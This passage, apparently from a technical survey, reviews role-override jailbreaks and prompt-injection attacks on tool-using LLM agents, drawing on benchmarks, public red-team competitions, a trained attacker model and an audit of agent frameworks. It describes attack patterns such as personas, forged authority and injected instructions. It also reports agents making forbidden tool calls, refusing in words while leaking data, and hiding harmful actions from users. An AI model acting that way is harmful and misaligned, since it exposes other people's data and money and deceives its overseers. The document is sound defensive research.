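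In tests by Laddha and colleagues, moving the operator's instruction to the end raised its success by 20 to 48 points on Qwen 3 and by 12 to 20 points on gpt-oss, although the probe result suggests that repeating the role late in a conversation would be useless. Even then, Qwen 3 followed the operator's instruction in a majority of conflicts in only three of ten configurations, and an attacker's text benefits just as much from coming last.

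### What role-override prompts do

A role-override prompt can assign the model a new persona, claim a higher rank, declare the old task finished, or redefine the rules. Many do several of these at once.

In a persona prompt, the writer asks the model to play a character without the limits of its real role. The best-known example, DAN ("do anything now"), spread on the web in early 2023. In a rank prompt, the writer claims to be an administrator, or claims that the model has entered a special mode in which its usual limits do not apply. Such a prompt imitates authority much as Ye and colleagues describe.

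Declaring the task finished is less confrontational, because the model does not have to break a role that has already ended. The order of messages may help such a prompt. Qwen 3 was 17 to 29 points more likely to follow the later of two conflicting instructions when it came after the task than when both came before it. Laddha and colleagues suggest that text after a task may read as a correction. A prompt can also keep the role but change what it permits, for instance by telling the model that a support ticket contains configuration settings. Forged reasoning often does this by inventing a condition under which the request is allowed.

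Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) made the first large measurement of such prompts in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*. They collected 78 jailbreak prompts from a website and sorted them into ten patterns. Some form of pretending, such as a persona or an invented experiment, appeared in 97% of the prompts, while 18% claimed higher privileges. They combined each prompt with 40 forbidden questions and asked each question five times. GPT-4 answered none of 25 requests about illegal activities without a jailbreak, but answered 70% of such requests with one.

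Two of the eight topics, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, turned out to have no restrictions, and the models answered every question about them. The last column of the table excludes both.

| Pattern | Prompts | Reported success | Success on the six restricted topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated jailbreaking: the model acts out being jailbroken | 2 | 93.5% | 91.3% |
| Superior model: the prompt invokes a supposedly more powerful model | 10 | 93.3% | 91.1% |
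| Character role play | 70 | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Program execution: the question is an input to a program whose output the model predicts | 2 | 69.0% | 58.7% |

Judging by the counts, these rates come from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. The ranking is also weak evidence about the patterns, because the highest and lowest rates come from two prompts each and most prompts mix patterns. Liu and colleagues report an average success rate of 87.2% for GPT-4, but in their own results that figure belongs to GPT-3.5. GPT-4's rate, calculated from the counts, is 74.6%, or 66.1% without the unrestricted topics. The models had no tools, so all of these rates measure how often they produced forbidden text.

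Several newer models resist well-known jailbreak prompts. Ye and colleagues report success rates of 0% to 4% for plain harmful requests and standard jailbreaks on o4-mini, the gpt-oss models and the GPT-5 family. They took the jailbreak rates from OpenAI's own model cards. But resistance varies between models. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues phrased the user's conflicting instruction as a jailbreak, two Llama models followed the system message at most 2% of the time, while Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-E4B and gpt-oss-20b showed no comparable drop.

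In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) describe how two open models released in 2026 responded to requests to change role. Qwen3.6 refused to enter an "unrestricted" mode and offered to summarise the rest of the document. Gemma 4 described a request to play an all-powerful auditing program as a jailbreak technique. However, of 2,000 injections of many kinds, 747 succeeded against Qwen3.6 and 335 against Gemma 4. Gupta and Tembey then took some of the failed attacks and added a short statement that the embedded instruction was authoritative. They added 53 successful versions for Qwen3.6 and 234 for Gemma 4 to their set. They kept only the successful versions, so these numbers do not give a success rate for the added statement.

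Many models now recognise a flamboyant persona and can easily refuse it. The conflicting instructions that Laddha and colleagues tested were mostly about things like field names and file locations, which contain nothing that a model is trained to refuse, and the models often failed to follow the operator. The shop's rule about whose orders to fetch is more like those instructions than like a ban on weapons advice.

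### Attacks fitted to the agent's role

A generic persona, such as a film villain, can also stop an agent from working, because the agent may no longer produce plans that its executor can use. *Evil Geniuses* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents a system that rewrites an agent's existing role to remove its restraint while keeping its functions. One model writes the new role, another checks whether it still fits the original, and a third tests whether it produces harmful answers. The cycle repeats until a version passes both checks.

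The rewritten role could cover a whole group of agents, such as an invented software company, or a single member. Language models running without an agent framework did not explicitly refuse 45.96% of harmful questions under company-wide roles and 39.62% under single-agent roles. These figures include useless answers, so the share of fully harmful answers may be lower. Tian and colleagues also report that success rose with the number of agents, which they attribute to a domino effect in which one jailbroken agent's messages influence the others.

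These experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and assumed an attacker who can edit the system prompt, which a customer of the shop cannot do. Later results suggest that attackers do not need this access and that it is not always enough. In the PEAR benchmark, harmful text worked about as well when placed after the user's request as it did in the planner's system prompt. In tests by He and colleagues, Claude Code refused subagent roles that explicitly described harmful behaviour.

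More recent attacks fit their wording to the agent's current task and leave the role's text alone. In one test by Gupta and Tembey, Qwen3.6 had trusted instructions to translate a text and never reveal a secret word. The text said that the model was no longer a translator and asked for the word. The model revealed it once a statement was added that this was the controlling request. In another test, a note inside a support ticket asked for administrator addresses and account details. The model left its task to answer, but it had no such information and made up likely addresses and common default passwords.

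### Testing the explanations

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* distinguishes three kinds of failure: missing an instruction, seeing both instructions but ranking them wrongly, and reasoning correctly but still giving a reply that breaks the rule. Role confusion best fits wrong ranking, since the model treats one speaker's text as another's. It doesn't fit cases where a model recognises an attack and goes along with it anyway, which competing objectives explain more easily. Gupta and Tembey cite such a case from a study of Qwen3-8B by Jianshuo Dong and colleagues. In 47% of the 634 turns where a probe had correctly flagged an injection, the model explicitly recognised the risk and still took no defensive action.

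Wei's account is harder to use for prediction. It implies that attacks stop working once training covers them, which fits the decline of the DAN prompts, but an operator cannot use it to identify in advance which inputs training has missed. The role probe gives a score before the model writes anything. Ye and colleagues sorted 626 forged-reasoning attacks by how strongly the model represented the forgery as its own reasoning. The success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. Part of this rise reflects the effect of rewording, since half of the attacks were reworded versions of the other half.

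Their test on agents avoids that problem. They put the same command, to send out a file of secrets, on web pages in 212 framings. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% when the model represented the command least like user text to 70% when it represented it most like user text. The relationship also held among framings that claimed the same role, so the claimed role alone does not explain it.

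Gupta and Tembey compared several such internal measurements on Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. They scored each by the chance that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A measure of how far the model's attention shifts from the trusted task to the outside text scored 0.95 and 0.89 on successful attacks, and 0.69 and 0.64 on failed ones. Their version of the role probe also did better on successful attacks. A detector trained to recognize injections did better on failed attacks, scoring 0.90 and 0.98, compared with 0.64 and 0.82 on successful ones. An override seems more likely to fail when the model's internal state clearly reflects an attack, and more likely to succeed when the model's attention shifts to the outside text. But these are correlations from two models, and Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that differences in wording, length or type of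 attack could produce them.

Experiments that reword a forgery or delete an agreeable opening change only the input, so they show that the wording matters but not which internal process produces the effect. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) argues that a model can internally give too much weight to the user's request. To test this kind of explanation, researchers have to change the model's activations directly and see whether its behaviour changes.

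Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from Llama-3.1-8B's activations which side of a conflict the model would follow. It was 97% accurate, compared with 80% for one given only the type of conflict and the phrasing. For each of four conflicts, they trained a separate classifier to find the direction in the activations that pointed towards following the system message. They averaged the four directions and added the result to the activations at one layer while the model wrote its reply. The share of coherent replies that followed the system message rose from 13% to 53%.

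This is the most direct causal evidence among these studies that a model's choice between operator and user depends on an internal state that others can change. But two of the eight combinations of conflict and direction stayed near zero, and a direction that better separated the two outcomes raised compliance to only 16%. Balp-Straffon and colleagues report that an earlier attempt, in *Who is In Charge?*, used directions based on social cues and did not reliably change which instruction the model followed. They tested their own intervention on one small model and four conflicts over matters such as verb tense and list style, and they leave open whether it would work for conflicts that involve safety.

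## What a jailbroken agent does with its tools

If a customer jailbreaks the shop's planner, the planner follows the customer instead of its role. It may stop planning and write text for the customer, such as an essay the shop never meant to offer. Or it may keep planning and calling tools, but for the customer's purposes.

A text answer can contain only what the model learned in training and what is in its context. In the shop, the context holds the role, the tool descriptions and the rows for the customer's own order, so the customer learns little of value. A text answer is more dangerous if the operator puts a password in the system prompt or the harness loads notes from other customers' conversations. But if the planner keeps calling tools, the customer can reach whatever the tools can, which in the shop means 40,000 customers' orders.

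The jailbreak's wording affects what an agent does with its tools. Many older jailbreak prompts were written to get forbidden text out of chatbots, so they include instructions about the form of the answer. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) adapted a chatbot jailbreak for agents by replacing its references to free-form answers with references to tool calls. The rest of the prompt needed little change.

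### How the harness reads the model's output

A common kind of harness continues the agent loop as long as the model's messages contain tool calls, and treats a message without one as the final answer. The test software in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report on a public attack competition, works this way. In such a harness, if the agent writes an essay outside its assigned role and includes no tool call, the loop ends and no tool runs until the customer writes again.

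This kind of harness also runs a tool call regardless of the text around it. In the loop used in *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), a model can write that it must refuse and still include a tool call in the same message. The harness runs the call and continues for up to ten turns.

An agent with a separate planner may have less room for free text. In the PEAR benchmark, for example, the planner has to return a plan in which every step names a tool. If a jailbroken planner wrote an essay instead, a strict harness would reject it and perhaps retry, while a lenient one might pass the essay on to the user. Neither harness would stop the more harmful output, a well-formed plan that serves the attacker, because a parser checks a plan's form and not its purpose.

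Some model providers let developers force the model to make a tool call. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that this setting reduced refusals in most of the models they tested. They suggest that a provider may implement it by writing the start of the call for the model, which makes it look as if the model has already accepted the request. Starting a chatbot's reply with words of agreement has a similar effect.

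Tool calls that fail to parse can also make an agent look safer than it is. AgentHarm reports that Llama 3.1 models often made syntax errors in their tool calls during the benchmark's development, and it describes a special prompt used to try to prevent them. Calls that don't run do no damage, but the resulting low harm score doesn't show that the model was unwilling to cause harm.

### Four levels of harm

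The 2025 competition included scenarios at each level of harm. At the lowest level, the agent gives an answer outside its role. In one scenario, the agent's system prompt forbade it to use French, and the attacker had to make it write in French.

At the next level, the agent discloses its instructions or context. A calendar assistant in the competition had rules against revealing its system prompt or any session information. Such a leak may do no harm by itself, but an attacker can learn from it which tools exist and which rules to get around.

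An unauthorised read is more serious. In one competition scenario, a medical clerk agent had access to the records of 100 patients. The system prompt gave the current user's ID and told the model never to call the lookup tool for anyone else. The tool took a user ID as its argument, so a model that ignored the rule could enter another patient's ID. The competition report shows a conversation in which an attacker obtained another patient's records this way.

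An unauthorised change ranks highest on the scale. In the calendar scenario, the attacker aimed to delete all of the user's events for 2025, and in another, to overwrite a different user's entry in a database.

The clerk's prompt had one rule against looking up other patients and another against telling the user about them. An agent can break the first rule while still following the second. The lookup is unauthorised either way, but the attacker gets the data only if the agent includes it in a reply or sends it out through another tool.

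The scale is only a rough guide to damage. A leaked password could lead to far worse losses than one improper refund. A shop can also reverse a refund, but not the disclosure of an address to a stranger.

### Refusing in words while calling the tool

Cartagena and Teixeira tested whether a model that refuses a request in words also refrains from acting on it. They built agents for six fields: drug trials, finance, school administration, human resources, law and computer infrastructure. Each agent had four or five mock tools that returned invented data, including planted personal details. A program identified forbidden tool calls, so the main score did not depend on another model's judgement.

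Every field had seven attack scenarios:

- a persona that ignores restrictions
- a persona that has supposedly received administrator access
- a user who claims high office, such as a regulator or a senior partner
- a request to act as an unrestricted data analyst and compile a full profile
- an invented emergency
- a harmless-looking task that carries protected data out in the arguments of a tool call
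- a plain request for restricted data

Cartagena and Teixeira classify two of the seven as baseline requests that use no jailbreak technique. They also wrote two legitimate requests per field as controls.

Each scenario ran with three system prompts. One was neutral, one told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, and one encouraged it to call tools freely. Each request had two wordings, one that named the tool and one that didn't. The harness blocked forbidden calls in one third of the runs, silently recorded them in another third, and did neither in the rest. With six models and three repetitions, this gave 13,533 usable attack runs and 3,887 control runs, all from two days in February 2026.

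A run counts as a GAP case if the model attempted at least one forbidden tool call, but its final reply contains a refusal and shows none of the planted personal data. It counts as a LEAK case if the model attempted at least one forbidden tool call and its final reply shows any of that data.

The table gives percentages of attack runs. In each pair, the first figure is for the neutral prompt and the second for the prompt with safety instructions.

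| Model | Attempted a forbidden call | Refused in text but attempted the call (GAP) | Showed personal data after the call (LEAK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 / 5 | 2 / 1 | 11 / 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 / 27 | 21 / 7 | 46 / 19 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67 / 43 | 4 / 5 | 48 / 33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79 / 62 | 4 / 7 | 42 / 32 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70 / 36 | 8 / 6 | 46 / 22 |
| GLM-4.7 | 77 / 40 | 7 / 4 | 57 / 31 |

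GPT-5.2's text and tool calls diverged most when the system prompt encouraged tool use. It refused in text in 266 of those runs, but in 211 of those refusals (79.3%) it had also attempted a forbidden call. For Claude, the share was 7.2%. Safety instructions reduced these mismatches, called GAP cases, but 219 remained, 167 with one forbidden call and 52 with two.

In these cases, the model refuses in its final reply, after the tool calls. This is less alarming for lookups, because the model may have fetched the data, recognised what it was and declined to pass it on, leaving the attacker with nothing. For a tool that deletes records or sends money, however, the refusal would come too late. Data can also leave the agent through tool calls even when the reply doesn't reveal it. GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced social security numbers with placeholders in its text but included the real numbers in its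 tool-call arguments.

Blocking also seems to inflate the count. A model notified that its call was denied will naturally tell the user that it can't help, and the scoring program may count this as a refusal. Cartagena and Teixeira classified 511 GAP cases from the runs without blocking, about 6% of those runs. The published rates imply roughly 1,000 cases in all, so about half came from the third of runs in which the harness blocked the call. The divergence is real, but 6% is a better estimate of how often it happens when nothing blocks the call.

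The LEAK column matters more for an attacker who wants data. Under the neutral prompt, every model leaked personal data far more often than it refused in text while calling the tool. An unprotected agent would probably leak more often than these rates suggest, because they include runs with blocking, which cut leaks by 6 to 31 percentage points depending on the model. Blocking did not detectably change how often the models attempted forbidden calls.

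Claude's rates were low because it often called no tools, making no call in 74% of attack runs under the neutral prompt. When the researchers counted only runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in just 11% to 24% of them. They conclude that Claude mostly avoids tools and doesn't follow policy better than the other models. This may be unfair to Claude, since almost any call to a data tool was forbidden in these scenarios, so making no call was usually the right response. Claude also triggered no false alarms in 648 control runs, which is consistent with either explanation.

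In the controls, agents sometimes exceeded their authority without an attacker. The models made calls that counted as forbidden in 3.8% of legitimate requests, and DeepSeek did so in 14.2%. In one case, the user asked DeepSeek to check a single logging setting. It found the value and then requested the entire configuration, including secrets.

Claude often acknowledged the risk in its written reasoning and then went ahead anyway. A keyword search suggested that this happened in 222 of 254 failed runs, though the count is approximate because the search's error rate has not been measured. In one infrastructure run, Claude identified the persona as a jailbreak and decided not to play along, but then reasoned that the tools had their own access controls and requested four production secrets. The requests failed because the harness was blocking forbidden calls in that run, which Claude had no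 way to tell in advance.

The main results pool all seven scenarios, so they do not show how much more likely models are to comply when a user claims to be an administrator than when the user makes a plain request. The mock tools returned data to any caller, so the results measure what models attempt. A real database with its own permission checks would reject some of these calls.

### Whether a jailbroken agent stays competent

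A jailbreak might make a model ignore its rules but also leave it too incoherent to complete a task. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed AgentHarm partly to test this. The benchmark has 110 basic tasks, or 440 with variations, in 11 categories of harm such as fraud and harassment. Each task requires several tools, usually in a particular order. The harm score is the share of a task's checks that the agent passes, such as whether it sent an email to the right address. Each harmful task is paired with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, ordering a forged passport is paired with reporting a lost passport to a consulate.

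One jailbreak template, used on every model with one attempt per task, raised GPT-4o's harm score from 48.4% to 72.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 13.5% to 68.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 15.7% to 56.1%. Claude's refusal rate fell from 85.2% to 16.7%. Some models complied with most harmful requests even without a jailbreak, such as Mistral Large 2, which refused 1.1% of them and had a harm score of 82.2%.

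To measure competence, Andriushchenko and colleagues compared scores on tasks that the model did not refuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on harmful tasks with the jailbreak and 82% on their harmless counterparts. GPT-4o scored 84.2% and 89.9%. Its larger loss may come from leftover safety training, since it sometimes accepted a task but then, for example, wrote a respectful message when the user had asked for an insulting one. The comparison is inexact because refused tasks are excluded from one side and may differ in difficulty from the rest, but it would still have revealed a large loss of skill.

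AgentHarm's tasks were fairly easy, and its tools were simple imitations. It also measures misuse rather than privilege escalation, because the user asks for help with a crime and the agent usually needs no access that the user lacks.

AgentHarm tested models from 2024 or earlier. The newer experiments below don't repeat its comparison with harmless versions of the tasks, but they also provide evidence that jailbroken agents can still operate their tools, because they generally count an attack as successful only if the agent made the specific forbidden call.

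### Public competitions

The security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute held a competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with prizes totaling $171,800. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 anonymized models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. They made about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 of which got an agent to break its policy.

Every model failed in every scenario at least once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives success rates by type of violation:

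| Type of violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of confidentiality | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Pursuit of a forbidden objective | 7.0% | none reported |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These are shares of user sessions, and a session can contain many attempts. Measured per attempt, the overall rate was about 3.4%.

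Indirect attacks worked much better than direct ones, which is surprising because developers train models to give tool output less weight than user messages. Differences between the scenarios may explain part of the gap. The clerk in the direct scenario had a rule that named the forbidden tool call. The calendar assistant, which attackers reached through the description of a local event, had only a general instruction to delete events when explicitly asked. The table therefore doesn't show that a given agent is five times as easy to attack indirectly.

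Role overrides were among the most common methods. Attackers imitated the markers of a system message and either added an exception to one rule or replaced the whole role, and variants of this method worked on all models and in all scenarios. Other attackers forged the model's reasoning or pretended that a new session had begun. In a few cases the agent broke its policy without dropping its role. One agent was allowed to charge at most $35 a vial for insulin. A participant told it that the new vials were ten times as concentrated, and the agent sold 1,250 of them at $350 each, treating the price as within the rules. The organisers regard this as a false positive because the scenario required a deliberate violation, but in a real deployment the sale would still have been unauthorised.

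The organisers selected 4,700 attacks from the successful entries and ran them against 19 models, including some that were not in the competition. A single attack per scenario broke the policy in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the figure was close to 100% for most models. These rates are for an attacker who already has a collection of proven attacks, which is a stronger position than starting from nothing.

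*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that tested only indirect attacks. Its 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, 37 of which counted towards the main results. They made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools through structured requests (4.82%), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%).

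To succeed in most scenarios, these attacks had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and also reply to the user without any sign of it. In one example, an assistant marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the action in only 1% to 3% of attempts. A jailbroken agent that can misuse a tool and write a plausible reply that hides it in the same turn is clearly still competent.

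Other rules favoured the attackers, who could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as upper limits for single-turn attacks. The rates are also averages over very different scenarios. Attackers made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 but succeeded in only 13 of the 37 scenarios.

The success rates per attempt were similar, 3.4% in 2025 and 3.2% in the successor, but the models, the scenarios and the definition of success all changed, so the rates do not show that agents stayed equally vulnerable. The organisers have continued the series, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

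Attacks that worked on strong models also worked on weak ones much more often than the reverse. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded on Opus. An attacker who cannot test on the target therefore does best to develop attacks on a well-defended model.

### A model trained to attack agents

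The competitions relied on people, who are slow and expensive. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained a small language model to do the same work. Their attacker, based on Qwen2.5-7B, has no tools, but it exchanges messages with an operator agent, based on the larger Qwen2.5-32B, that can use a simulated bank, inbox, travel service or team chat. The attacker receives the agent's replies and shortened tool results, but not the agent's internal state. The environment contains no other text from an attacker, so any success must come from the conversation.

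This resembles the shop's problem, because the attack targets data and actions that only the agent can reach. A program checks whether the agent made the required tool calls or revealed the protected data. Nellessen and Kachman used this result as the main reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. A second model also rewarded coherent attempts, and the attacker received a penalty if the agent refused or ended the conversation. The attacker started without any examples of successful attacks, and training took 156 hours of computing time on A100 graphics processors.

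The test used 41 tasks not in the training set, with 100 attempts at each. The trained attacker succeeded in 67.0% of attempts. The same model without the training, but instructed to manipulate the agent, succeeded in 1.7%. Refusals fell from 66.8% to 10.0%. On tasks it could solve, the trained attacker needed 1.3 attempts on average, compared with 52.3 for the untrained one.

The contrast partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept only tasks on which an untrained attacker had succeeded at most 6% of the time, which guaranteed a low baseline. They had also created the full pool of 575 tasks by varying details of a smaller set, such as document numbers, so some test tasks may closely resemble training tasks.

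The attacker learned to write short commands in an official tone, not to persuade as Nellessen and Kachman had expected. Allowing it up to three turns instead of one raised the best success rate during training only slightly, from 73.1% to 77.4%.

They then tried the single-turn attacker, without further training, on other models. In the table, "plain request" means the untrained attacker had the goal but no advice on how to manipulate the agent.

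| Model behind the agent | Plain request | Untrained, told to manipulate | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Meta SecAlign 8B | 20.0% | 8.0% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.4% | 3.3% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 0.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not reported | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
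| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out the forbidden action in 40.7% of attempts when the attacker pursued its goal through plain requests, so the transferred training added about 15 points. The gain on DeepSeek V3.1 was twice as large. Nellessen and Kachman compare their results mainly with an attacker instructed to manipulate. That attacker did worse than plain requests on both models, so the comparison makes the training look more effective than it was.

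On the last three models, the trained attacker did no better than an untrained one. GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku refused at least 99% of the time, even though both are small and Claude 3 Haiku dates from early 2024. The attacker had learned a weakness of particular models. These results don't show how well an attacker trained against GPT-5 Nano would have done.

Meta SecAlign 8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training against prompt injection, yet it complied with attacks more than three times as often as the original. It also complied with 20.0% of plain requests, compared with 0.4% for the original, so it seems to have become less likely to refuse in general. SecAlign's training teaches the model to distrust text in a separate input meant for outside data. Nellessen and Kachman did not use that input because their attacker talks to the agent as a user, just as a customer of the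 shop would.

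## How the agent's permissions become the attacker's

Overriding an agent's role gives an attacker new access only if the agent can do something that the attacker may not. Let P be the set of actions that the agent's credentials allow through its tools, M the set of actions that the attacker can make the model request, and A the set of actions that the attacker already has authority to take. The attacker's gain is

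G = (P ∩ M) − A

which means every action that lies in both P and M but outside A. Escalation is possible if G contains at least one action.

Even a complete jailbreak gives the attacker no new permissions if the attacker is already authorized to do everything the agent can do. The attacker also gains none from an agent with very broad permissions if they can't get the model to use those permissions.

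An operator can look up P in the configuration of the tools and accounts, and A in the business's own rules. M is much harder to determine because it depends on the model, the prompt and the attacker's skill, and a model update can change it suddenly. Testing is of limited help. If a model resists 1,000 randomly chosen attacks, its true failure rate on such attacks could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, and the rate may be higher against real attackers, who don't choose their attacks at random.

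In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) therefore assume that the attacker fully controls the model. M then contains every call that the tools accept, so the gain is P − A. This worst case overstates what most attackers would achieve, but an operator can calculate it before deployment without testing any attacks.

### A shared account and the customer's own identity

For example, an online shop with 40,000 customers might run its support agent's query tool on a shared database account that can read every order. A customer who used a jailbreak to override the agent's role could then read the orders of the other 39,999 customers.

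Suppose the shop changes only the account. The harness takes the customer's identity from the login session, where the model can't alter it, and the database runs each query under that identity. A jailbroken model can still request every order, but it gets back only that customer's rows.

The table shows how many other customers' orders the attacker can read under each arrangement, assuming a model that keeps its role makes no mistakes.

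| Account that runs the queries | Model keeps its role | Customer overrides the role |
|---|---|---|
| Shared account that can read every order | 0 | 39,999 |
| The customer's own identity | 0 | 0 |

A more resistant model slows the attack but doesn't change the figure of 39,999. In the 2025 public competition, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. If each of a customer's attempts independently had that chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 97%. At 0.5% per attempt, it would be 39% after 100 attempts and more than 90% after 500. One success may be enough, because a single query can return every row.

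The tool's design also affects how quickly an attacker can extract data. If the query tool accepts an order number and returns one order, the attacker has to go through the numbers one at a time, and the shop may notice the traffic. Unless something stops the attacker, they can still retrieve every order the tool can access.

The same calculation works for the refund tool if only staff may approve refunds after thirty days. The attacker bought a $60 pair of shoes 45 days ago. If the refund tool uses an account that can refund any order, the override gets the attacker $60 that the rules don't allow. The agent could also refund other customers' orders, and with one $60 order per customer, the shop could lose up to $2.4 million.

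Most of that money would go back to the cards that paid for the orders, so the attacker would profit only from the shoes. A refund tool that also accepts a destination account would be far more dangerous, since the attacker could send every refund to one account.

If the payment service runs each refund under the customer's identity and enforces the thirty-day rule itself, it rejects late refunds and refunds of other people's orders, even if the attacker has jailbroken the agent.

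Some refunds depend on more than the customer's identity and the dates. If the shop refunds lost parcels with no time limit, a jailbroken model could request a refund for the correct customer even though the parcel arrived safely. The payment service would have to check the carrier's record to catch this.

### When the attacker is not the user

In an indirect injection, the attacker usually has much less authority than the user, so running queries under the user's identity limits the damage but does not eliminate it.

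For example, a stranger plants text in the delivery note on a customer's order. If the agent runs under that customer's identity, the stranger can use it to access only that customer's orders. If a supervisor who may read 5,000 customers' orders opens the note and the agent runs under the supervisor's identity, the stranger can access the orders of all 5,000. If the agent uses the shared account, the stranger can access the orders of 40,000 customers, whoever opens the note.

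Baig and colleagues describe the general case for services with several client organisations, called tenants. An attacker who controls the model can reach the rows of every tenant whose data the user is allowed to see, even if the user was working on just one of them. The service may check every request correctly and still release the data, because the user is entitled to it.

An outside attacker also needs a way to get the data out. The shop's agent replies to a customer who attacks it directly, but if a stranger attacks through a delivery note, the reply goes to the victim. The stranger then learns nothing unless the agent can also send an email, publish a comment or write somewhere the stranger can read. Unauthorised changes such as refunds or deletions don't require a way to get data out, because they take effect immediately.

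To see how often agents go beyond their task, Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials with tools that query hotel data. Each user was entitled to data from several hotels but was working on only one. In the main version, the tool took a hotel's number as an argument and checked that the user was entitled to that hotel's data.

They tried three kinds of text: a normal-sounding business reason for comparing two hotels, a forged command in the user's message written to look like a system directive, and an instruction hidden in data the tool returned, such as a guest's note. The table shows how many trials ended with the tool releasing the other hotel's data. It leaves out two small local models, which had only one or two trials of each kind.

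| Model | Ordinary business request | Forged command from the user | Instruction in returned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6, three sizes | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Claude refused every forged command but fulfilled every ordinary request, so an operator who tested only its resistance to jailbreaks would have badly underestimated M. Several agents mentioned that the user might lack authorisation for the other hotel, then included its figures anyway. The tool served all 26 out-of-scope reads that agents attempted after an ordinary request, including two from the local models.

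These results measure departures from a task, and not all of them would be privilege escalation. A user who is entitled to both hotels gains nothing new by making the ordinary request. The last column comes closest to an attack by an outsider, and only Gemini failed in it. The trials had no attacker to receive the data, so they don't cover the final step of such an attack.

In another version, Baig and colleagues added to the prompt a standing rule against going outside the current hotel. No agent broke it in 33 trials with the ordinary request. Claude had failed all 18 trials without the rule and failed none with it, so a written role clearly has some effect. But they tested the rule only on Claude and GPT-5.6, which had refused all the forged commands without it. The trials don't show whether the rule would work on GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini, where a forged command succeeded every time.

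### Offering a tool and authorising a call

A harness has to decide which tools to offer the model, but whether each call may go ahead is a separate decision. Developers can easily mistake the first for the second. The shop gives its agent a refund tool because some customers are entitled to refunds, but the customer in the current conversation may not be entitled to a refund of $60 on order 8123.

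When the model requests that refund, the harness can check that a refund tool exists, that 8123 is a valid order number and that 60 is a number. A request to refund a stranger's order passes all these checks. To authorise the call, the software needs facts from outside the model's output, such as who is logged in, who placed the order and when. If it takes those facts from the model, an attacker who controls the model can supply them.

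Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined how three widely available frameworks handle this. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are general toolkits for building agents, while the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic read specific versions of the public source code, following a tool call from the model's output to its execution, and looked for a check that examines the actual argument values and blocks the call unless a rule permits it.

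All three frameworks restrict which tools or actions a model may use. None of them authorises the argument values of each call by default:

- LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check the form of the input, and run it. Developers can add a step in which a person approves the call, but it isn't there by default.
- LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and runs it with the model's arguments. If the name is wrong, the model receives an error message, and the framework doesn't treat the call as a security event.
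- The Stripe toolkit lets developers list the permitted actions and use a key with limited rights. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, currency, customer and other details that the model supplies.

Mellafe Zuvic then demonstrated the problem on LangChain with a simulated payment service. The agent had one tool that changed the account receiving a merchant's payouts and another that issued refunds. The test used a fixed tool call to represent a compromised model's output, rather than running a model. The call named an attacker's account as the new payout destination. LangChain ran it, and the simulated service recorded the change. When a separate program first checked the account against a list of the merchant's verified accounts, it rejected the same call. In a similar demonstration, LlamaIndex also executed the unauthorised call, but there was no such demonstration for Stripe.

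One independent researcher conducted the audit, tested no live service, and does not claim to have found a new vulnerability in any of the products. A framework that runs a function an agent's developer registered is working as documented. The developer can put the ownership check inside the refund function, where it will hold whatever the model requests. The findings show that developers have to add this check themselves, but not how many deployed agents lack it.
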